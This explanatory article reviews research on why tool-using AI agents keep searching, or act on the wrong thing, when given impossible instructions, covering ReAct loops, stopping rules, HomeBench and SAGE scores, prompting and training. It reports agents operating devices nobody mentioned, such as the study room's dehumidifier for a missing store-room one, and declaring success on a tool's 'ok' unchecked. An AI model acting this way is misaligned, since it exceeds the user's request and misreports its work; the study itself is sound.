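# Why tool-using AI agents fail to stop on impossible instructions, and what it costs

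## What is an observe-reason-act loop, and what makes it stop?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks, not only to answer questions. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, search a website or switch on a light. An agent therefore pairs the model with a much simpler program that reads the model's output, performs the action it specifies, and returns the result to the model as text. The pair repeats this cycle of observing, reasoning and acting until something ends it. Coding assistants, research assistants, home-control systems and some robots work this way.

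The cycle suits tasks that take several steps and cannot be fully planned in advance, but it is less suited to tasks with no solution. If a user asks an agent to turn on a lamp that does not exist, the agent may search for it repeatedly, adding to the cost each time, or it may turn on a different lamp. How this can happen depends on a few details of the loop, especially the conditions under which it stops.

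### Tokens, context windows and tool calls

Language models read and write text in tokens, short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read in one call. The user's instruction is only a small part of what an agent reads. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the context window also holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the conversation so far, and the inputs and outputs of every tool. All of this text accumulates during a run.

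A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example `set_power("bedroom_lamp", "on")`. The surrounding program, not the model, recognises the format, runs the matching code, and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

The model retains nothing about the run between calls. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history again with each request. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes an option in which the company's servers store the conversation and the developer sends only the new part. The model still has to read the earlier text, however, so each step of a long run involves more reading than the step before it.

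### The loop in nine lines

Stripped of error handling, the program around the model looks like this:

```
history = [system prompt, tool descriptions, instruction]
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return the text of reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(tool call)
        add result to history
```

Real products surround these lines with much more code, but the core is this small. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints almost the same loop for controlling robots and describes it as the one that drives coding agents. Coding agents often run several tool calls per pass, but the robot version runs only one because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict.

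Suppose a household assistant has two tools, `list_devices`, which returns the devices in a room, and `set_power`, which switches a device on or off. The user asks it to switch on the bedroom lamp. The model reads the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the instruction, and replies with the call `list_devices("bedroom")`. The program runs the call, which returns a lamp that is off and a blind, and adds this result to the history. The model reads everything again, including the result, and replies with `set_power("bedroom_lamp", "on")`, to which the tool returns "ok". On the third pass, the model replies "The bedroom lamp is on", with no tool call. The condition in the fifth line is now true, so the program gives the reply to the user and ends the run.

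That request took three turns. A turn is one pass through the loop: one model call and any tool calls the model requests. (OpenAI also uses the word for a whole run, from instruction to final answer.) The model read the instruction three times, the list of devices twice and the "ok" once. The program never checked that the lamp had come on, so the closing sentence is based on the tool's "ok" and the model's interpretation of it.

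### ReAct and its finish action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known form of the loop. It combined chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, with prompting a model to choose actions. Researchers had mostly studied the two techniques separately.

In ReAct, the agent at step t chooses its next action based on its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of observations and actions so far. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. It is only added to the context, where it can inform later steps. If the model writes during an impossible task that the lamp does not seem to exist, that is also just a thought, and the loop continues until the model takes an action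 that ends it.

For question answering, that action was `finish`. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, three actions on Wikipedia. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string. `finish[answer]` ended the task. The model learned the format from worked examples in its prompt, six for HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify.

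The loop also had a limit of seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER. If a run reached the limit without answering, the program abandoned the loop and took a majority vote among several chain-of-thought answers, which the model wrote without searching. The researchers chose these limits because further steps brought no improvement. Among runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% took seven steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% took five on FEVER. With the fallback, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.1% on HotpotQA and from 60.9% to 62.0% on FEVER. Much of the HotpotQA gain came from the vote, which scored 33.4% on its own, without any searching.

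In FEVER, the model could also report that it could not settle a claim by calling `finish` with the verdict NOT ENOUGH INFO. That option came from the dataset, where it is one of three labels, rather than from the loop. HotpotQA had no such label, and all six worked examples in its prompt ended in a definite answer. Even on FEVER, the model sometimes chose NOT ENOUGH INFO wrongly. For the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, it made two searches, found no text that mentioned both, and finished with NOT ENOUGH INFO, although the correct label was REFUTES. Giving up on a task that has a solution is a false stop, and any remedy for endless searching risks causing more of them.

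The same experiments also showed the opposite fault. In some runs, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not break out. Yao and colleagues examined by hand a sample of 50 HotpotQA runs with wrong answers. They attributed 47% to reasoning errors, a category that includes these loops, and 23% to searches that returned nothing or nothing useful. They suspected that the loops came from always choosing the most likely next token when generating text, and left the question to later work.

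### From a finish action to a missing tool call

Most current systems have kept the cycle but dropped the `finish` action. Models now produce tool calls in a format that a program can detect reliably, so the program can end the run when a response contains no tool call. LangChain's *Agents*, the guide to a widely used framework (ready-made code for building agents), still describes the ReAct pattern by name. A run there continues until the model gives a final output or the run reaches an iteration limit. OpenAI's loop returns a result when the model gives a final answer with no more tool calls.

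GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the company's command-line coding agent. It calls the program "purely mechanical" and the model "the decision-maker for when to stop", and says the program makes no hidden model calls for planning, evaluation or completion checking.

This convention is simple but ambiguous, because a reply without a tool call may mean that the agent has finished, has given up, or has a question for the user. GitHub therefore separates two events: one that always fires when the loop ends, and another that fires only if the model explicitly declares the task complete. If the loop ends without that declaration in autopilot, the agent's unattended mode, the program inserts a message urging the model to continue and restarts the loop. The message also instructs the model, if it hits an error, to try to resolve it rather than declare the task complete, which is sensible when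 the task has a solution.

In some designs, the model still ends the loop with an explicit action. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research prototype that stops on an action named `finish`, much as ReAct did. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a completion tool that takes a status of success or failure. The failure status gives the model a dedicated way to record that it could not do the job, but the model may still not use it.

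### Three ways a run can end

All of these are forms of model-controlled exit, in which the run ends because the model stops calling tools or gives a final answer. Runs ordinarily end this way, and it is usually the only ending that leaves the user with a message about the task. Strands Agents, another framework, calls it "the normal successful termination", a label that would apply whether the final message was "The lamp is on" or "There is no lamp".

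A hard limit is a cap on turns, time, tokens or money that the program enforces whatever the model returns. For example, OpenAI's framework raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish such a cap from an exit that the model controls. They classed a loop in one open-source project as unbounded even though it would end once the model stopped producing tool calls, because nothing outside the model's output guaranteed that the calls would stop.

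A hard limit stops an agent based on effort, which is a poor guide to whether a task is possible. In an example from Anthropic, an agent repairs failing tests in four turns. A cap of two would have stopped it before it edited the file, even though the task was possible.

Finally, a run can break down for technical reasons, typically because the context window is full. The history grows with every turn, and once it exceeds what the model can read, the agent cannot continue. Many programs postpone this by compaction, which means shortening or summarising the history. The Strands loop also ends with an error when a reply is cut off at its own length limit.

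A run can also end when a person cancels it or a safety filter blocks a reply, but neither ending is specific to impossible tasks.

### Invalid instructions and early stopping

An invalid instruction, which some researchers call an infeasible task, is one that the agent cannot carry out with the things and tools available. A device may be missing, as when the user asks for the garage lamp but the garage has no lamp. A tool may be missing, as when the user wants the electronic front door lock locked but the assistant can only list devices and switch them on or off. Or the instruction may be a question with no answer, such as the year in which Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes, won her third.

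The same instruction can be valid in one house and invalid in another, so an agent can rarely judge validity from the wording alone. An invalid instruction also differs from a vague one. If the user says "Switch on the lamp" in a room with two lamps, the agent only needs to ask which one. It is harder to tell an impossible task from a difficult one, because a search can come back empty either when the thing does not exist or when the agent has not yet looked in the right place.

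For an agent, early stopping means ending a run because the task is impossible or the run is making no progress, before a limit forces it to end. The term's older and better-known meaning, from machine learning, is halting a model's training once its performance on held-out data stops improving. LangChain's code also has a setting named `early_stopping_method`, but it determines what the program returns after a run has hit its limit.

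The nine-line loop handles the garage request the same way as the bedroom one. `list_devices("garage")` returns a freezer and a door. The program adds this result to the history and calls the model again, as it would if the list had contained a lamp. Programs usually handle tool errors the same way. Strands Agents passes them back to the model as results, so the model can recover or try something else.

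Some published loops have even stricter stopping conditions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Its control loop stops only after a declaration of success or when the step budget runs out. If the model replied that a statement was impossible to formalise, the program as printed would store the reply and call the model again. When the budget ran out, it would return "Failure", the same word it returns for a solvable problem that needed a few more steps.

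Designers can build checks into a loop. Wang and colleagues' robot program runs an evaluator after every manipulation, whether or not the model requests it. But the evaluator judges only whether the last action succeeded, not whether the task is possible.

Most frameworks offer a hard limit, but the basic loop doesn't test whether a task is possible. An agent built on the loop can still stop on an impossible one. If the model replies "There is no lamp in the garage" and calls no tool, the run ends on its second turn. The loop does nothing to bring about that reply, so the outcome can differ between models even when the program around them is identical.

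## What does such an agent do with an instruction that cannot be carried out?

An agent that receives an invalid instruction may reject it, act on something else, or keep searching. Smart homes are convenient for studying this because each home has a fixed list of devices, and a program can check every command against it. The diagnosis that the observe-reason-act loop is to blame also comes from smart-home research. In *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared SAGE, a home agent built on this loop, with two systems that do not use it. They attributed SAGE's very poor overall score to its inability to stop early, but their figures support only part of that explanation.

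An agent that cannot carry out an instruction should tell the user why. *SimuHome* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for home agents, includes a request to turn on a humidifier in a living room that has none. The agent must check the device list, confirm that the humidifier is missing and tell the user, without changing any device. Timing can also make an instruction impossible, as when a user wants the washing finished by 5:30 and the machine needs longer. The agent should then explain the problem and suggest the earliest possible time.

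In *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a newer benchmark, an agent passes only if it refuses, gives the right reason, doesn't claim to have acted, and doesn't contradict any of its tool results. The benchmark doesn't penalize looking around the house without changing anything, so an agent can pass whether it searches once or thirty times.

### HomeBench: valid, invalid and mixed commands

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 170,000 commands for 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. The commands fall into five categories. A command for one device is either valid or invalid, while a command for several devices is entirely valid, entirely invalid, or mixed, with some parts possible and others not.

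The program that chooses the devices for each simulated room also lists the devices the room lacks. For example, a living room gets either an air conditioner or a heater and a fan, and the program lists whatever it leaves out. The researchers built invalid commands from these missing devices and from functions that a device does not have, then used GPT-3.5 to turn each command into everyday English. One result was "Pause the media player in the living room", for a living room without a media player. The correct output is the fixed text `error_input`.

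These commands are easy to get wrong because if the living room has no media player, another room may well have one. The devices come from 15 types, so a home with 47 devices has about three of each type on average.

Li and colleagues tested models with a single model call and no tools. The prompt contained the state of every device, the methods for controlling it, and an instruction to output `error_input` for anything that did not exist. One version also included four worked examples, two of which contained `error_input`. The model only had to notice that something requested was missing from a text of more than 3,000 tokens.

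Even so, models often failed. When a user asked to set the storage room's air purifier to strong mode, GPT-4o wrote the command even though no such device existed. In a real home, that command would probably have failed harmlessly, but a command to a real device in the wrong room would have taken effect.

### SAGE and its exits

Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023) built their agent, SAGE, on the ReAct format. Its main loop chooses among tools for user preferences, television schedules, email and devices, and some of these tools are agents with their own loops. To control a device, SAGE calls a planner that reads a list of devices and what each can do. It then fetches detailed documentation and sends the command.

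SAGE relies on the model to end each loop by choosing a special "terminate" action. The program also raises an error if the model's output is too malformed to read, but the published algorithm has no step limit.

One of SAGE's tools is more likely to produce a wrong match than a rejection. It handles phrases such as "the light by the piano" by comparing the user's description with a photograph of each device. A vision-language model turns the description into a vector t and each photograph into a vector vᵢ, and the tool selects the device with the greatest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

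selected device = argmaxᵢ cos(t, vᵢ)

Some device always has the highest similarity score, even if none fits. Rivkin and colleagues describe no minimum score below which the tool would return "none", so if the home had no light by a piano, the tool would return some other device.

In forced grounding, an agent carries out an invalid instruction on the nearest thing that does exist. ("Grounding" means connecting words to actual objects.) The agent appears to the user to have obeyed, but it has changed a device nobody mentioned.

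Rivkin and colleagues tested SAGE on 50 tasks in a home with two televisions, a refrigerator, a dishwasher and four lights. With GPT-4 it completed 75% of them, compared with 30% for earlier approaches. The tasks covered vague requests, personal preferences, lasting instructions and chains of commands. There was no category for missing devices, which HomeBench included when it tested SAGE.

### The diagnosis and the store-room dehumidifier

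Jin and colleagues ran SAGE on HomeBench and reported an overall score of 1.77%. They argued that SAGE has no mechanism for stopping early on an invalid instruction and instead keeps calling search tools until it forces a match or fills its context window.

They illustrate this with one case. The user asked for the intensity of the dehumidifiers in the store room to be set to 0, but the home had no such device there. The correct output was `error_input`. SAGE produced this command instead:

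```
study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)
```

SAGE replaced the store room with the similarly named study room and acted there, which is a clear example of forced grounding. HomeBench describes its homes in text, without photographs, so the error probably came from the language model itself rather than from SAGE's photo-matching tool.

The case is weaker evidence for exhaustive searching, because Jin and colleagues show only SAGE's final command. SAGE may have searched twenty times before issuing it or gone straight to the study room. Jin and colleagues also don't report how many search calls, turns or tokens SAGE used on HomeBench, or how many runs filled the context window.

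It is also unclear how closely their version of SAGE matched the original. They name two search tools, `scan_devices` and `query_devices`, but neither name appears in the original list of SAGE's tools. The original planner receives the device list at the start, so it should not need a long search to discover that a device is missing.

### Exact match and F1

Two measures appear in these studies. Exact match, which Li and colleagues call success rate, gives credit only if the whole output is right. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the agent's operations that are correct, with recall R, the share of the required operations that the agent got right:

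F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a user says "Switch on the bedroom lamp, close the bedroom blind and switch on the garage lamp", and the garage has no lamp. The correct output is to switch on the bedroom lamp, close the blind and return `error_input` for the garage lamp. An agent that does the first two and ignores the garage has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8. An agent that does the first two and switches on the hall lamp instead has a precision and recall of 2/3, for an F1 of about 0.67, though both agents score zero on exact match.

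F1 therefore gives an agent considerable credit even when it has operated the wrong device. Exact match gives no credit in that case, but it penalizes a forgotten reply as heavily as an unwanted action. Neither metric measures how long the agent searched.

### The results by category

The table gives the exact-match scores from Jin and colleagues and the number of commands of each kind in HomeBench's full test set. The baseline is a single pass with four worked examples. Their own two-stage method checks a command before acting on it.

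| Type of command | Commands in test set | Single-pass baseline | SAGE | Two-stage method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid, one device | 6,187 | 66.96% | 48.63% | 50.40% |
| Invalid, one device | 6,765 | 14.07% | 29.84% | 87.04% |
| Valid, several devices | 245 | 37.55% | 9.09% | 50.00% |
| Invalid, several devices | 97 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 38.46% |
| Mixed, several devices | 4,072 | 0.49% | 1.77% | 24.49% |
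| Overall, as published | 17,366 | 29.98% | 1.77% | 58.56% |

A loop that cannot stop should do the most damage on invalid commands for one device. SAGE failed on 70% of these commands, which is a serious fault in a system that controls a home, but the baseline, which has no loop, failed on 86%. Jin and colleagues describe the baseline's result as a strong tendency towards forced grounding, so by their account the fault does not require a loop.

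SAGE scored lower than the baseline on valid commands, by 18 points on commands involving one device and 28 points on those involving several. An inability to reject impossible instructions does not explain these failures, because the commands could be carried out.

The overall score of 1.77% is almost certainly a mistake. It is identical to SAGE's score on mixed commands, and it cannot be an average of the five categories. The two-stage method's scores show why. Apart from invalid commands for one device, its best category is 50.40%, yet its overall score is 58.56%. If w is the share of invalid single-device commands in the test, then:

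58.56 ≤ 87.04w + 50.40(1 − w), so w ≥ 0.22

SAGE got 29.84% of those commands right, which alone puts its overall score above 6%. Its true overall score is probably much higher. Weighting each category by its size in HomeBench's test set reproduces the baseline's 29.98% exactly and gives 58.5% for the two-stage method, very close to the published figure. The same weights give SAGE 29.5%, about the same as the baseline, so SAGE would not have suffered the collapse that the diagnosis was meant to explain.

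The three systems probably weren't tested on the same commands, either. The baseline's scores exactly match those that Li and colleagues published for the same model on the full test set. That set has 245 valid commands for several devices, and SAGE's score of 9.09% on such commands is impossible with 245, because 22 correct answers would give 8.98% and 23 would give 9.39%. Jin and colleagues describe HomeBench as having 2,500 instructions, which may be the size of the sample they used. A sample of that size with HomeBench's proportions would contain only about 14 entirely invalid commands for several devices, so SAGE's zero in that category means little. It would contain more than 900 invalid commands for one device, so SAGE's lead there is unlikely to be chance.

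### Did SAGE reject the right commands?

An agent that outputs `error_input` more readily will do better on invalid commands and worse on valid ones, so a higher score on invalid commands does not prove better judgement. SAGE's results follow this pattern. Jin and colleagues do not report how many valid commands SAGE rejected, so some of its apparent success may have come from a tendency that also caused false stops.

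Li and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment without a loop. To shorten the prompt, they gave a Qwen model information about only the rooms that a retrieval program selected as relevant. The program often selected the wrong rooms, and for 74% of single-device commands it returned no useful information about device states. Scores fell on valid commands but rose on invalid ones. When the prompt omits a device, a model will tend to respond as if the device does not exist, which happens to be correct for an invalid command.

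The scoring may also have undercounted SAGE's rejections. Under Jin and colleagues' definition, a rejection counts only if the system outputs `error_input`. SAGE normally answers in ordinary language, and Jin and colleagues do not explain how they converted its answers to this format. If SAGE sometimes replied that it could find no dehumidifier, the scoring may have counted that as a failure.

### The effect of the model

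All the HomeBench runs by Jin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with about seven billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), which is a poor fit for SAGE. In *AIoT Smart Home via Autonomous LLM Agents*, a revised account of the system, Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues explain that they tuned every prompt for GPT-4 and that weaker models often failed even to format their replies correctly. They ran the same loop on the same 50 original tasks with different models. With GPT-4, SAGE failed all three attempts on only 3 tasks. With Claude 2.1 it failed 47, mostly because the model formatted its replies badly or chose the wrong tool.

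Some of SAGE's failures on HomeBench may therefore come from a small model struggling with a complicated set of tools. Without a breakdown of the failures, we cannot tell these apart from failures caused by a missing stopping rule.

The choice of model also makes a large difference when there is no loop. With four worked examples in the prompt, the models that Li and colleagues tested rejected between 0.15% (Mistral-7B) and 88.36% (o3-mini) of invalid single-device commands. Qwen2.5-32B rejected 69.33% and the larger Qwen2.5-72B only 35.77%, so size alone did not determine the result. These gaps are far wider than the 16 points between SAGE and the baseline.

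Newer models do better still on the harder commands. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on HomeBench's entirely invalid commands for several devices, where Qwen2.5-7B had scored zero. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max each reached 84.54%. Qwen3.5-9B, which is not much larger than the model that ran SAGE, reached 63.89%, but it got only 10.91% of the corresponding valid commands right, too few to be much use as a home agent.

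### A comparison with and without the loop

A fairer test would add the loop while keeping the model and commands the same. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) came closer to this by running six models on 250 mixed commands from HomeBench, once in a single pass and once in a ReAct loop. The scores are F1 percentages.

| Model | Single pass | ReAct | Change |
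|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.7 | 85.4 | −1.3 |
| grok-4-1 | 86.3 | 88.0 | +1.7 |
| gpt-5-mini | 86.2 | 85.3 | −0.9 |
| deepseek-r1 | 79.0 | 77.7 | −1.3 |
| qwen-2.5-72b | 46.4 | 45.4 | −1.0 |
| gemma-2-27b | 34.3 | 27.7 | −6.6 |

Three of the four strongest models lost about a point with the loop, and grok-4-1 gained nearly two. Only gemma-2-27b, the weakest, lost much. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez say this supports the view that smaller models struggle in agent loops, but the evidence is thin because qwen-2.5-72b also scored poorly and lost only a point. Their margin of error is up to 6.2 points per score, larger than every change except gemma's. By contrast, single-pass scores differed by as much as 52 points between models.

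When the researchers used software to improve the single-pass prompts with training examples, every model scored 0.9 to 10 points higher with those prompts than with the ReAct loop.

These results are not directly comparable with SAGE's. The device lists were in the input, so the agent had little to discover through the loop. Every command combined possible and impossible parts, and the researchers report no separate rate for rejecting the impossible ones. They also scored agents by F1 averaged over commands, so an agent could operate a wrong device and still keep much of its score. The study shows that a loop need not ruin performance on commands with impossible parts, but it does not measure how often forced grounding occurred.

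The same researchers ran a separate set of 25 tests about recovering from failures such as power cuts and lost connections. Agents generally did about as well as single-pass models or slightly better, but the margins of error were mostly eight points or more.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also connected an agent to a working installation of Home Assistant, a popular home-automation program, and asked it for information from parts of the system that they had blocked it from accessing. After its direct route failed, the agent tried to get the information through the tools it did have, and could not. They do not report how many attempts it made or what ended the run.

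## Why does the agent keep going instead of reporting that the task is impossible?

Trying another approach after the first one fails is often right, but it is a mistake when the task is impossible. In *SimuHome*, four models carried out ordinary device commands, and more than 40% of their successful runs included an invalid tool call that the agent then corrected.

An agent may keep going for four reasons. The program may give the model no clear way to report failure. The tool results may not prove that what the agent is looking for is missing. Training may have rewarded the model for persisting. The record of earlier steps may also make similar steps more likely. All four can apply in a single run.

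### Prompts that ask only for an answer

In the nine-line loop, a model can stop by replying without a tool call, but some programs keep running after such a reply. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents the standard agent in Inspect, the software that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes for testing models. This agent runs until the model calls a tool named `submit`. If the model replies without a tool call, the program adds a message asking it to "proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and to call `submit` if it believes it has completed the task. Neither instruction fits a model that has just reported a missing lamp, because it has no next step to take and has not completed the task.

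The default prompt also doesn't tell the model that it can report a task as impossible. It describes the model as "attempting to submit the best possible answer" and directs it to call `submit` when it has completed the task and has an answer. The model could still submit "There is no lamp" as its answer.

UK AISI gives two reasons for the design. Models sometimes stop calling tools by accident, for example by announcing a call without making it. An explicit submission also lets the program score an answer and give the model another attempt. Both reasons make sense for a test whose tasks have solutions. Developers can rewrite the message, or remove the `submit` tool so that a reply without a tool call ends the run.

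*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the prompt affects whether agents quit. It ran 12 models through 144 scenarios in ToolEmu, a simulation in which a language model generates the tool results. The baseline was a standard ReAct prompt that didn't mention quitting. A second prompt added that the agent could quit at any time, and a third listed four situations in which it must quit, such as needing more information to act safely. The baseline agent could already quit by giving a final answer that explained the problem, so the three conditions differed only in the wording of the prompt.

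Merely mentioning the option to quit had a modest effect. Averaged across the models, agents quit about 10% of tasks with the second prompt and 25% with the third. Safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by 0.17 and 0.40 respectively, while helpfulness barely changed. Bonagiri and colleagues say the models have a "compulsion to act" that the option to quit does not overcome on its own.

Quit rates varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of tasks when told it could quit and 72% when told under what conditions it must. Llama 3.1 8B quit almost none with either prompt. GPT-5 quit fewer than 1% with the first prompt and 12% with the second, but it also had by far the highest baseline safety score, so it may have had less reason to quit. The scenarios were vague and risky rather than impossible, and the researchers report no baseline quit rate, so the study is only indirect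 evidence of how a better prompt would affect an impossible task like the one with the missing lamp.

An agent may also keep going even when the prompt recommends a way to stop. In an experiment on vague but achievable requests, *SimuHome* gave GPT-4.1 a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged the model to use it when unsure. GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 10 of the 28 cases it had originally failed.

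### Searches that prove nothing

An empty search result may only mean that the query was wrong. An agent looking for a garage lamp can search for "garage lamp", then "garage light", then "ceiling light". Each new wording is reasonable to try, and there is no clear point at which trying another becomes pointless. Each failure should lower the agent's estimate of the probability that the lamp exists, but how much depends on the reliability of the search, which the agent usually has no information about.

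Tools can make this worse. When a page was missing, ReAct's Wikipedia search offered five similar titles, which gave the model five more places to look. *SimuHome* has a documentation search that takes a query and the number of results wanted, and a search of that kind normally returns something even when nothing fits. A tool that lists everything has the opposite effect. SimuHome's `get_room_devices` returns every device in a room, so one call shows whether the garage has a lamp.

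An agent can discover some obstacles only after it has started. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, which makes one task in each pair something the agent should decline or query. In 97 pairs, the agent can discover the obstacle only by using its tools, for instance when a tool fails or two records conflict. It cannot refuse such a task at the outset, so it has to abandon a plan it has already begun.

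Searches do sometimes go on in this way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) includes an appendix quoting an annotation of a failure in WebShop, a simulated online shop, which describes "an endless loop of query reformulation and paging through irrelevant results". The annotation does not establish that ambiguous search results caused the loop.

Agents sometimes keep going even when they have conclusive evidence that a task is impossible. GPT-4.1 failed 15 of the 100 *SimuHome* requests that asked about or tried to control a missing device. In 14 of them it had noticed the problem but responded wrongly, and the other was an error by the model that graded the answers. In another category, a user wanted the kitchen warmer but the kitchen had no heat pump, so the agent switched on the one in the living room. Uncertainty about whether the kitchen had a heat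 pump does not explain that choice.

GPT-4.1 failed 111 of 150 requests with contradictory times, and in 95 of those failures it never detected the contradiction. The agent could look up the current time or a washing machine's remaining minutes, but no single tool result contained the contradiction, so it also had to compare these figures with the user's claims.

### Training on tasks that have answers

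Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If every problem has an answer and only correct answers earn a reward, the model never gets a reward for saying that a problem is impossible.

The reward scheme in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) shows how unanswerable problems change this. A correct answer to a solvable problem earns 1, as does "I don't know" to an unanswerable one. Everything else earns 0. Suppose the model judges that a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and that it would get the problem right with probability p if an answer exists. Refusing then earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p, so refusing pays when:

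q > p / (1 + p)

If a model has a 50% chance of solving an answerable problem, it earns more reward on average by refusing once the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds one third. In a training set with no unanswerable problems, refusing always earns 0, so even a wild guess earns at least as much.

Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They had another model create unanswerable versions of the problems, for example by deleting a necessary condition. They also instructed the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. After training on solvable problems alone, the models refused at most 2% of the unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test set, substantially less than before training.

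Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised refusals on that test to between 73% and 90% for the three larger models. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached only 1%. Qwen2.5-7B also refused 94% of factual questions such as where all aliens are located, up from 1%. Accuracy on solvable mathematics fell by 5 points or less on most tests, but by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not harm its other tasks.

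These models answered questions without tools. In a test closer to an agent's situation, *SimuHome* fine-tuned two models on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1, half of them on impossible requests. Gemma3-4B's success rate rose from 32% to 58% on questions about missing devices and from 8% to 30% on commands to missing devices. Qwen3-32B improved from 66% to 88% on the questions, but only from 68% to 74% on the commands, a difference of three requests. Neither model gained as much on possible requests, and Gemma's success on possible device commands fell slightly. The training therefore mostly improved the models' ability to recognise and decline impossible requests.

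It is harder to show that training explains the behaviour of commercial models. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, observe that agent benchmarks mostly assume solvable tasks and reward persistence. They also found that a larger Llama model stopped less often than a smaller one, and attribute this to training that favours engagement over refusal, but they inferred that explanation from the models' behaviour. Across 17 models, Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. That fits the training explanation, since practice at solving tasks would not teach a model when to stop.

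### Earlier steps that invite more of the same

A language model learns by predicting how text continues. If the history contains five failed searches, a sixth is a plausible continuation, whether or not it would help.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes lead it to make more. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. A reply counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later reply count as wrong.

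Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but not the errors in them. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a correct history, did worse after a flawed one. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before replying were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models try to complete the task rather than continue the pattern of earlier answers, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the history may have helped.

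The researchers also read annotated failures from more realistic agent tasks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled this effect, depending on the benchmark. But their categories were broad and included inefficient plans and misjudged progress.

An agent's failed tool calls are a closer match to endless searching. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether recording such a call discourages a model from repeating it. If C is the history before the call, a the failed call and e the error message, the benefit of the record is:

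G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, e)

A record of the failed call made all six models tested more likely to repeat it. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54% after the failure.

Gumaan then replaced the error with a message that did not show whether the call had worked. This version produced 83% of the effect, so most of the effect came from having the call's text in the history, which the models tended to copy. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference.

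The six models had only 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. The failed calls were correct calls that had been deliberately corrupted, and the models would rarely have written them on their own. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, but three models from one family accounted for nearly all of these.

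In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and found what at first looks like the opposite. They defined a loop as a repeat of an earlier tool call, with identical inputs, that returns the same result. In 300 histories from an agent running Qwen3-8B, they either kept or removed the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

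The two studies agree that models repeat themselves more when the record of a failed attempt is removed. In Gumaan's full runs, deleting the failed attempt produced more repetition than any other method, because the model faced the same situation as before and made the same choice. So a record can be better than none even if it leads a small model to copy a call.

Compaction is therefore one cause of repetition. On CodeGym, a set of multi-step tool tasks, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the program summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens. But missing records don't explain all of the repetition, since in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context.

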